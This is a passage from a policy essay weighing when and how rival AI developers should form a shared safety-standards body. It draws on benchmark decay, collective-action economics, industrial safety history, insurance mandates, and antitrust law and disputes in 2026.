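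The Act's duties for high-risk systems will also start later than planned, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date is 16 months after the original one. The Commission proposed the delay largely because the standards were not ready.

Yet the drafters were also writing standards before practice had settled. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers passed the Act before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into wide use. Security researchers have since classified the main ways to attack agents, but Nannini and colleagues report that this work came after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard. The drafters recognise that agents raise distinct problems, but The Future Society, a nonprofit, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to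 fully address risks from agents".

Someone who favours waiting could fairly conclude that Europe set its timetable before it knew what to standardise. But the delay also gives providers of high-risk systems at least another year without the duties, and in that time each can become more settled in its own practices.

### Tests that expire

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, can go out of date before a committee finishes its work. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human reviewers had checked. It became the usual measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer useful for that purpose, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

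OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If a shared body had written a pass mark on this benchmark into a safety standard, it would have penalized some models for correct work and rewarded others for remembering answers.

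Still, the benchmark's wide use probably helped expose its faults, because so many developers had reason to ask why their models kept failing the same problems. Tests that developers keep private get less of this scrutiny. A shared body with staff to check and replace problems might have caught the errors sooner.

The time needed to write a standard can be compared directly with the pace of AI. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. If a standard takes *T* months to write and task length doubles every *d* months, then by the time the standard is finished, task length has grown by a factor of

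2^(*T*/*d*)

With a four-month doubling time, the length of tasks that models can manage would double six times, a factor of 64, during the 24 months it takes to develop a standard. If work on the standard began when models could manage one-hour tasks, it would finish when they could manage 64-hour tasks, about eight working days. The table also gives results for a seven-month doubling time, roughly METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

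| Time to write the standard | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

The trend may not last, and a standard does not lose value in proportion to these factors. A set of test problems may be useless after six doublings, but it could still make sense to limit how much more a model helps an attacker than the tools available in 2021 did.

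These figures also don't show that a body should start later. If a standard always takes 24 months to write and the trend continues, it will be six doublings behind when it is finished, no matter when work begins. The body would do better to write faster or to standardise something that changes more slowly.

### Ways to act before good practice is settled

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), Dean Ball proposes governing through procedures instead of fixed goals. Ball points out that lawmakers had tried to define the most advanced models by characteristics such as the computing power used in training. Many of these definitions would have missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Developers also update models almost weekly. Ball would therefore set rules for a company's research, internal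 processes and approach to safety instead of for each model.

A procedural standard could require developers to test before every release, replace a test once every model passes it, and let a third-party evaluator repeat the work. These requirements would still apply after a new benchmark appeared. The most defensible argument for forming a body early also begins with procedures, so the two sides disagree mainly about when to set specific tests and thresholds.

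A company can follow a procedural standard perfectly and still use a bad test. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this problem in *Position*. ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, governs how a company manages security, whereas an AI standard also has to cover how the model behaves. The paper proposes a machine-readable label for each AI system, with separate parts and version numbers so that it can be revised as the technology changes. Version numbers would help with safety tests too, since readers could see which edition a developer had used. But the label covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data, not dangerous capabilities. Those would be harder to include because developers have not agreed on how to measure them.

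A consortium could follow the IETF's staged approach by publishing a test as experimental and recommending it only after two laboratories had run it separately on the same model and got similar results. It could decide later whether to make the test mandatory. Members would gain experience with a common method before any of them had to rely on it.

Ball himself proposes several competing private regulators, licensed and overseen by government. Each developer could choose whether to join one. The regulator would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The regulators could differ in their costs, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. This would let some rules take effect now while governments learned which approaches worked.

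A developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they depend on a government that can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. Competition could also entrench several methods instead of one, since switching regulators would be costly for developers. Government could reduce this problem by requiring every regulator to run a few common tests alongside its own.

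## The case that outside pressure matters more than the date

A company can usually put off a shared safety standard for years with little harm to itself. On the third view, rivals form a body when something makes delay harmful to them, such as a bad accident, a threatened law or an insurer that refuses cover. The same pressure then determines whether the body changes anything, because members give up a settled practice only when keeping it would be worse for them. If so, a late body under heavy pressure should achieve more than an early one that faces no pressure.

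### Why rivals free ride on safety

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act even when acting would benefit every member. If everyone can enjoy the result whether or not they helped, each member weighs all of its own effort against only its share of the benefit.

Suppose a safety programme costs 3 and is worth 10 to an industry of five equal developers (the numbers are invented). Each developer would gain 2, so none would pay for the programme alone, even though the industry as a whole would gain 7 after costs. If one developer had 40% of the market and gained 4, it would pay the full 3 and the others would benefit without paying. Olson therefore expected small groups with a dominant member to do better than large groups of equals. Other groups need compulsion or a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on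 whether a member contributes.

Frontier AI has few leading companies, which makes voluntary cooperation easier. But *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies two further obstacles to voluntary programmes: adverse selection and moral hazard. Companies with poor records have reason to join because they gain the most from a programme's good reputation. Once they have joined, they can reduce their own efforts if nobody checks. A consortium that cannot inspect or expel its members is exposed to both problems.

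### A shared reputation

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found many groups that had overcome Olson's problem. They had protected shared fisheries, forests and water supplies with their own rules, as long as they could negotiate, observe one another and enforce their agreements. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King asked whether companies would do the same to protect a shared reputation.

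Researchers studied the American chemical industry. On 3 December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, and managers at other chemical companies found that the public now feared their plants too. In late 1989 the industry's trade association issued the first parts of Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach. The association required its members to take part from 1990.

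Barnett and King collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that had killed or injured someone, leaving out Bhopal itself as too extreme. They then measured how the share prices of other companies moved after each accident, in a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations. A share's abnormal return on a given day is

*AR* = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *R*ₘ)

where *R* is the share's actual return, *R*ₘ is the return on the whole market, and *a* and *b* describe how the share had moved with the market over roughly the previous year. If *a* is 0, *b* is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. A fall of 1.5% would leave an abnormal loss of 0.3%. Adding up these figures over the days after an accident gives an estimate of how much it hurt each rival.

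Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, it lowered them by about 1.1%, and afterwards the loss was negligible.

The programme seems to have worked by containing the damage from its members' own accidents. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so a company could benefit without joining. Barnett and King could not explain why companies joined anyway. One possibility they raise is that large customers pushed small suppliers to take part, since chemical companies buy heavily from one another.

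The evidence that a crisis makes rivals more dependent on one another is fairly good. Barnett and King allowed for the severity of each accident and found no sign that investors were just forgetting Bhopal. But they say they are agnostic about whether the losses caused the programme, and their study covers only one industry and one crisis.

Barnett and King cite earlier studies that found members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, which is the more troubling result for AI. They suspect that plant tours, advertising and quick explanations after accidents calmed outsiders. Pressure on reputation can therefore lead companies to form a body, and the body can even satisfy investors, without members changing much of what they do. An AI developer under the same pressure may find it easier to publish a reassuring report than to run a stricter test.

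### The threat of regulation

Companies may also act together to head off a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which citizens can demand regulation, but organising a campaign takes time and money. Companies in the model can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

In a simplified version, suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies voluntarily provide restraint worth 6, the law would give citizens only 4 more, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so they have no reason to start one. If the cost of campaigning falls to 2, companies have to provide 8. Companies therefore adopt stricter voluntary rules as the threat of a law grows, but the rules stop short of what the law would have required. If the threat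 fades, companies have less reason to keep the rules strict.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with data on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, since people who are already organised can campaign more easily. Companies reduced their releases where membership rose.

This supports the claim that outside pressure changes practice, but membership in conservation groups is an imperfect measure. Members may also complain to a plant's manager or avoid its products, so some of the effect may come from neighbours and customers. The data cover how much companies polluted and give little evidence on whether they formed a shared body to reduce it. A company might cut its own pollution to avoid a law while leaving the work of a consortium to others.

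Government can also matter after a body forms. Trout cites research arguing that a standing threat of further regulation helped sustain the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's safety body.

### Insurers and customers that can refuse business

An insurer or a large customer can refuse to do business with one company without punishing its rivals. Such a refusal is a good example of Olson's selective incentive, provided the insurer or customer distinguishes between companies. After Bhopal, a broker complained that the disaster had given insurance underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything involving chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public, so a careful company gained little from its care. Blanket refusal gives companies a reason to act together, though perhaps only to lobby. When the decision depends on an inspection, each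 company has a reason to pass it.

The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, sells cover only to members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. Car insurers went further and set up a shared tester themselves. They jointly fund an institute that researches safety and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, so manufacturers face a common test that they do not control.

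Large customers of AI developers, such as a government or a group of banks, could similarly refuse to buy any model without results from a common test. A small buyer acting alone would have little effect. Buyers also care most about failures that would hurt them, so few would have reason to demand an expensive test for biological weapons risk, where most of the victims would not be parties to the contract.

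### How much pressure a late switch needs

The example of five developers shows how outside pressure interacts with timing. At a switching cost of 5, the developers keep their own practices, because a joint switch would give each of them 9 instead of 10. If an insurer or government imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that keeps its own practice, staying put is worth only 8, so all five do better by switching together.

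A developer that switches alone still gets only 3, so it would need a penalty above 7. In general, if *k* others adopt the shared practice, switching pays when the penalty *p* satisfies

*p* > 7 − 1.5*k*

If, as before, every developer receives 1 of the 1.5 gained from each adopter, a common limit on risk needs more pressure than a common test, and the condition becomes *p* > 7 − 0.5*k*.

| Other developers that adopt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
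|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty must exceed, for a common test | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Penalty must exceed, for a common limit on risk | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

At a penalty of 2, a developer gains from adopting a common test only if all four others adopt it too. A switching cost of 3 with no penalty creates the same problem, and few developers would risk going first. A consortium therefore still has plenty to do when pressure is moderate. At a penalty above 7, the developers would switch without a consortium.

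The date still matters in this example, because it affects the switching cost. Before anyone has built a practice, a penalty just above 2 is enough to make a developer switch alone. Each extra unit of switching cost raises the required penalty by one unit. A large enough penalty can make up for a body's lateness, but someone outside the industry has to be willing to impose it.

### Disasters that produced a body and disasters that did not

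Histories of shared safety bodies tend to begin with a disaster. Four well-known examples are American, although one of the disasters, the Bhopal gas leak, happened in India. In Baltimore, visiting fire crews found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. In Brockton, Massachusetts, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory and killed 58 people. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor's core.

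| Shock | What followed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore fire, February 1904 | The National Fire Protection Association adopted a standard for hose couplings in 1905 | About 1 year |
| Brockton boiler explosion, March 1905 | The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code | About 6 years |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Nuclear operators founded INPO in December 1979 | 9 months |
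| Bhopal, December 1984 | The chemical trade association issued the first parts of Responsible Care in late 1989 | About 5 years |

INPO was a new organisation, but in the other three cases an existing association took on new work. An industry may therefore respond better to a shock if it already has an association that can organise the response. The lags also differ too much for a disaster alone to explain when companies act. Nuclear operators had a federal regulator that could revoke their licences, which probably made waiting riskier for them than for chemical companies.

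The table also has a selection problem. Historians of a safety body look for the disaster that prompted it, so they miss disasters that led to no such organization. Barnett and King describe a related mistake, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter called "bad functionalism". A researcher sees an institution, assumes that it solved some problem and infers that the problem caused it.

The nuclear industry is a case that the table would miss. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems. That year, Congress changed the law so that all operators would share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. Yet according to Trout, operators formed no effective self-regulatory body until Three Mile Island. They had been through a serious accident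 and had a financial stake in one another's safety, but they would pay only after a catastrophe.

An older case is the steamboat *Sultana*, whose boilers exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, killing more than 1,100 people. The disaster may have contributed to the opening of a specialist boiler insurer the following year, but it did not lead competing manufacturers to agree on a standard. Engineers did not produce a national boiler code until half a century later.

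A fair test would list every serious accident in several industries and calculate what share led to a shared body within, say, five years. That share would probably be low, since most of the accidents in Barnett and King's data are forgotten. It is too early to know whether the effect of the 2026 AI incidents will be closer to that of Three Mile Island or Browns Ferry.

### Making AI developers insure against catastrophe

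Trout (2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, to create outside pressure before a disaster. Governments would require the few largest AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm. An insurer exposed to enormous claims would have reason to inspect the developers, fund safety research and refuse cover to any that did not meet its conditions. If one insurer covered them all, its conditions would become a common safety regime.

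The proposal depends on the details of the mandate:

- It would cover catastrophes, because customers already punish developers for everyday faults.
- The required cover would be large. With a limit of about $100 million, insurers could sell cheap policies and wait for claims to teach them about the risk.
- A developer could not use a "pure captive", an insurance company that it owns and that insures only its parent. A captive would have little reason to be stricter than the developer itself.
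- The law would make developers clearly liable for the harm they caused, preferably whether or not they had been careless.

The last condition affects what kind of standard would emerge. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. A single insurer for the whole industry could then reduce claims by keeping normal practice undemanding, because stricter practice at one developer would expose the rest to lawsuits. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer followed normal practice, so it gains more from preventing it.

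A mutual would also address a problem that penalties cannot fix. Even developers that want to be careful can misjudge a model, and the chance that at least one will do so rises with their number. If each of five has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers that jointly owned an insurer would elect its board, which would give them some say over one another's conduct and could help catch mistakes.

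The main objection is that nobody knows how to price catastrophic AI risk. Insurers normally study past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer buys $20 billion of cover, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide. The expected claim is $2 million a year if the yearly chance of a total loss is 1 in 10,000, and $200 million if it is 1 in 100. The insurer would have no claims history to help it choose between those figures.

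Insurers facing this much uncertainty usually refuse cover, exclude the worst risks or charge high premiums. Trout expects they might ask for more than 10% of the policy limit, which would be over $2 billion a year in this example. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit, or $10 million to $100 million for the same amount of cover.

Trout answers by comparing how insurers have handled other catastrophes. They have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well, because they knew what kind of event to look for. They did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they had barely considered. Trout points out that governments and markets did not foresee those losses either, and that insurers improved once they had identified the risk. An insurer exposed to a huge claim also has to investigate the risk before losses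 accumulate.

This is a good reply to the claim that insurance would be useless, but the insurer would still have to decide which tests deserve a lower premium. Without past losses to learn from, it would be relying on judgement, and if it rewarded the wrong test, every developer would have a financial reason to keep using it. Insurance is therefore better at forcing companies to adopt the same practice than at identifying a safe one. It also didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, where the plant's operators already had liability insurance. Trout thinks a mutual insurer would have more influence than the conventional one they had then.

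### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against this view would be a body that changed its members' established practice without pressure from a law, an accident, an insurer or a large customer. The change would count only if members gave up something they had been using and replacing it took substantial money or effort.

Railways in the American South are close to a counterexample. In 1886 they agreed to narrow their tracks to nearly the width used in the North, and converted more than 11,000 miles in about two days. No government ordered the change, and it came late, after the companies had spent decades building to the old width. But trains could then run through to the northern lines, and each company gained from that directly. The case shows that outside pressure is unnecessary when a shared standard makes equipment compatible. A late, voluntary agreement on a safety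 limit would be much stronger evidence against the claim that outside pressure matters more than the date, because each company could have done better by staying out.

The view can also become too easy to defend. Almost every industry has a critic, a worried insurer or a politician threatening a law, so a historian can find outside pressure behind nearly any change after the fact. To test the view properly, a researcher would have to name the pressure in advance, state what a company would lose by resisting it, and check whether practice changed as that potential loss rose or fell. For AI, a good test would come if governments dropped their threats of regulation. If members of a shared body still paid for strict common tests and delayed models that failed them, something other than the threat would have to explain their behavior.

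## The case that a late body protects its founders

Companies that write a shared standard after building their own practices will usually start from those practices, because they understand them and have already paid for them. On the fourth view, the standard is then little more than the founders' practices written down. The founders change almost nothing, while their rivals have to rebuild their testing to match. The body can still look successful, because most of the industry ends up using one method.

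The five-developer example shows how this could happen without bad faith. Suppose the shared practice is what the three founders already do, so their switching cost is 0, while the other two developers face a cost of 5. If only the founders adopt it, each gets 11 instead of 10. If the other two join, each founder gets 14 but each newcomer gets 9, 1 less than before. The industry's total rises from 53 to 60, so the founders can sincerely call this progress. The other two would stay out if left alone, but if a government or a large customer penalises non-members by more than 2.5, both will join and bear the loss.

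### How a standard can raise a rival's costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a commercial motive for doing this on purpose in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost loses money from the start and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that it could raise the competitor's costs instead. A rival with higher costs tends to raise its prices or sell less straight away, even if it never closes. The company can profit even if its own costs rise too, as long as it gains more than that increase from higher prices or extra sales.

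For example, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal mining company alleged that large operators had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages across the industry. Large mines used more machinery and less labour per ton, so the same wage hurt small mines more.

Safety tests could have a similar effect, because many of them cost about the same whatever the size of the developer. Suppose a standard requires $20 million of testing a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales, and 10% for a company with $200 million. The large company's yearly gain from the standard is

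*mD* − *F*

where *D* is the sales it wins from the small company, *m* its profit margin on those sales and *F* the cost of its own testing. At a margin of 50%, it breaks even by winning $40 million of sales, a fifth of the small company's revenue. A founder that already ran the same tests would have no new costs, so it would gain from any sales it won.

The sum overstates the harm to a small company that is already established. A fixed yearly bill doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the company might absorb the cost without raising its prices. The bill matters more to people deciding whether to start a company and to their potential investors.

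A standard can also affect when a rival may sell its product. The aicentral commentary *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has influence over when a competitor's model clears it. Membership itself can be valuable too. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure, get access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model that the public cannot use. ProMarket warned that the coalition must not become a front for an illegal cartel.

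Founders could also protect themselves by setting a low standard. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had followed a published standard would have a ready defence if its model caused harm. The low standard would then hurt the public rather than rivals. Competitors have little reason to complain about a lax standard, so their silence is poor evidence that a body is working well.

### Two standards that harmed a competitor

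The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the country's boiler code, which many states and cities have adopted as law. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a new version of a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel's version waited briefly before acting, because moving water could make the level seem lower than it was. In 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades.

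John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and other company officials met with the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, implied that a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

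Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and complained. ASME sent a correction, but Hydrolevel continued to meet resistance from buyers and eventually went out of business. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable 6–3, even though its volunteers had acted to benefit a competitor, not ASME. The volunteers had appeared to speak for ASME, and buyers believed them because of its reputation. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage ASME to prevent such abuse.

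The second case concerned plastic conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that most American states and many cities have adopted. In 1980 Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, asked the association to approve its product alongside steel conduit. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to the members for a vote at the annual meeting.

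Steel makers feared the competition. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees who did not work on electrical products and a sales director's wife. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the product's safety. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

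The recruits had kept to the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that Allied Tube could not escape antitrust liability by arguing that it was trying to influence the governments that adopted the code. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedures keep members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

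Neither case shows how often this happens, since lawsuits that reach the Supreme Court are unusual. In both, the plaintiff's product differed from the established one, and buyers relied on a standards body's approval. ASME and the fire association were formal standards organisations with wide membership. An AI consortium that its leading companies fund and run would have fewer disinterested members to object.

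### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it proposes that companies in democratic countries could coordinate by agreeing on capability checkpoints. For example, a model able to exploit software flaws without help at a certain rate would have to meet set safety conditions before further development or release. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

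Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". According to The Indian Express, the essay said the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere and had accused the American laboratories of forming a "cartel", objected the next day. He did not oppose safety rules. The Straits Times quoted him as writing that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write them. Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising and has its own safety framework, which a shared standard might force it to change. Gomez therefore has an interest in the outcome, but a rival would also be in this position if the fourth view were correct.

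Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was also suspicious. Speaking for himself on 15 September, he said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. Ferguson objected mainly to companies asking for both at once, because the rules would make it harder to enter the market while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. An opinion piece in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, went further, claiming that only rich, established developers could meet the burdens Amodei wanted.

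Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it. His position may differ from Amodei's partly because Lehane was defending discussions about safety, while Amodei's proposal included limits on development.

A current and a former Justice Department official also thought existing law left room for cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, invited laboratories with a specific concern to meet him. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said companies needed no exemption for legitimate work on safety and security "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, pointed out that existing laws covered defective and dangerous products, with no exception for AI.

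By early October the request had grown well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This larger request made Ferguson's suspicion more reasonable.

### What American law allows

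Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by showing good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A safety motive alone doesn't make an agreement lawful under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low fees would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it depended on the premise that competition itself was harmful. A consortium can argue that a common test benefits competition by helping buyers compare models, but it would have more trouble arguing that the public is safer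 because its members agreed to compete less.

Most shared testing is in a fairly good position under antitrust law, but coordinated pauses are in a poor one. If five developers build a test together and each decides separately what to do with the results, they still compete on products and release dates. If they agree that none will release a model until all have passed, a court could see an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that courts could readily see it as such an agreement.

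Several existing arrangements reduce the legal risk of cooperation:

| Arrangement | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint FTC and Justice Department statement on cybersecurity, 2014 | Assurance that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns | Does not cover prices, output, costs or business plans |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators and defences | Coverage of most AI safety research is uncertain |
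| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for qualifying joint research, and lower damages | Excludes agreements to restrict output |
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's view of a specific plan | Does not stop private lawsuits |

A successful antitrust plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses. In the conduit case, the jury put the losses at $3.8 million, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million. Under the cooperative research act, a 1984 law on joint research that Congress later extended to production, companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture are liable only for the actual losses.

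Congress extended similar protection in 2004 to standards organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A body controlled by its three largest members might not meet those conditions. Even if it did, the protection would cover only the organisation, and the companies that take part in it would still be exposed.

A business review letter is the most direct option for a new body. Its founders would describe what they planned to do, and the department would say whether it intended to challenge the plan. They could ask about a shared hacking test separately from a common release threshold, so that doubts about the threshold would not delay the test. The FTC can issue advisory opinions for a similar purpose. Such guidance may persuade a court, but a rival hurt by the standard could still sue.

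### The missing guidelines

For more than two decades, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies weighed a collaboration's benefits against its harm and set out "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would not normally challenge. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, one zone applied when the collaboration and its participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market.

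The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In a February 2026 Justice Department release, he said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", and the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover.

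In its submission to that inquiry, the Mercatus Center argued that cooperation between AI companies can help competition, for instance by combining complementary skills. It thought the agencies should ask whether a collaboration was likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation.

There was no sign of a replacement by early December 2026. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on AI, which *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes as a memo about how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls. The memo covers a company's own use of AI, not what it may agree with competitors.

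OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have gained less from the old guidelines than the complaints suggest. Their combined share of the market for leading AI models is almost certainly well over 20%, so the main safety zone would not have protected them. Another zone might have helped, because it covered research collaborations if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. But neither zone protected agreements that were illegal *per se*. The companies mainly lost an official explanation that their lawyers could apply to a new plan.

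### Whether fear of antitrust has delayed AI bodies

AI companies have said that antitrust law makes cooperation harder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors could attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on what the law permits. Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies from cooperating, even when a court would eventually approve the plan. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny might have been the reason. That is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

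The timing does not fit the claim that missing guidance was the main obstacle. The old guidelines were in force throughout 2023, when the Frontier Model Forum began and safety frameworks were new. It was legally easier for developers to agree on common tests that year than it has been since, but they mostly built their own.

They also made little use of the Justice Department's offer to advise them. Five days after Amodei's essay, Woodward said that no laboratory had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering whether to update the cybersecurity statement to cover AI. A company held back mainly by legal doubt would probably ask for advice, although it might fear a slow or unwelcome answer. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked antitrust experts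 about AI safety cooperation, stressed that the agencies should respond promptly.

Legal doubt did not prevent all cooperation. In April 2026 the three companies were working together against Chinese developers that copied their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. The Justice Department's antitrust chief at the time said his staff discussed collaboration and information sharing in the industry "every single day". The companies cooperated where this protected something they sold, and by September they were planning a standards body without a waiver.

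Fear of antitrust has therefore probably narrowed what AI companies do together more than it has delayed them. It gives them good reason to avoid agreements about pauses and release dates, and perhaps some reason to avoid sharing unreleased models. It does not explain well why they lack a common test. Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption but often welcomed guidance, which fits this conclusion. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

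### How a body could answer the charge

Founders can reply that their practices are a sensible starting point because they have tested the most capable models. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but it is less convincing if the final standard never requires a founder to run a new test, change a threshold or delay a model. Rivals would have better reason to trust the body if its standard required at least some founders to do these things.

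The conduit case shows that open membership is not a sufficient safeguard. The steel makers won because almost anyone could join and vote. A consortium could limit the votes of any one commercial group and give seats to independent researchers, customers and smaller developers. It would also need appeals to be heard by people who had not made the original decision. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the subcommittee whose leaders had arranged the harmful letter, and by then James was its chairman.

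The body could also base its requirements on what a model can do, whatever the size of its developer. A company whose model could not help with a serious cyberattack might need only a screening test. If that test cost $200,000 a year, a company with $200 million in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, instead of 10% on full testing. A small developer with a dangerous model would still face the full requirements, which is reasonable because its size does not make the model safer.

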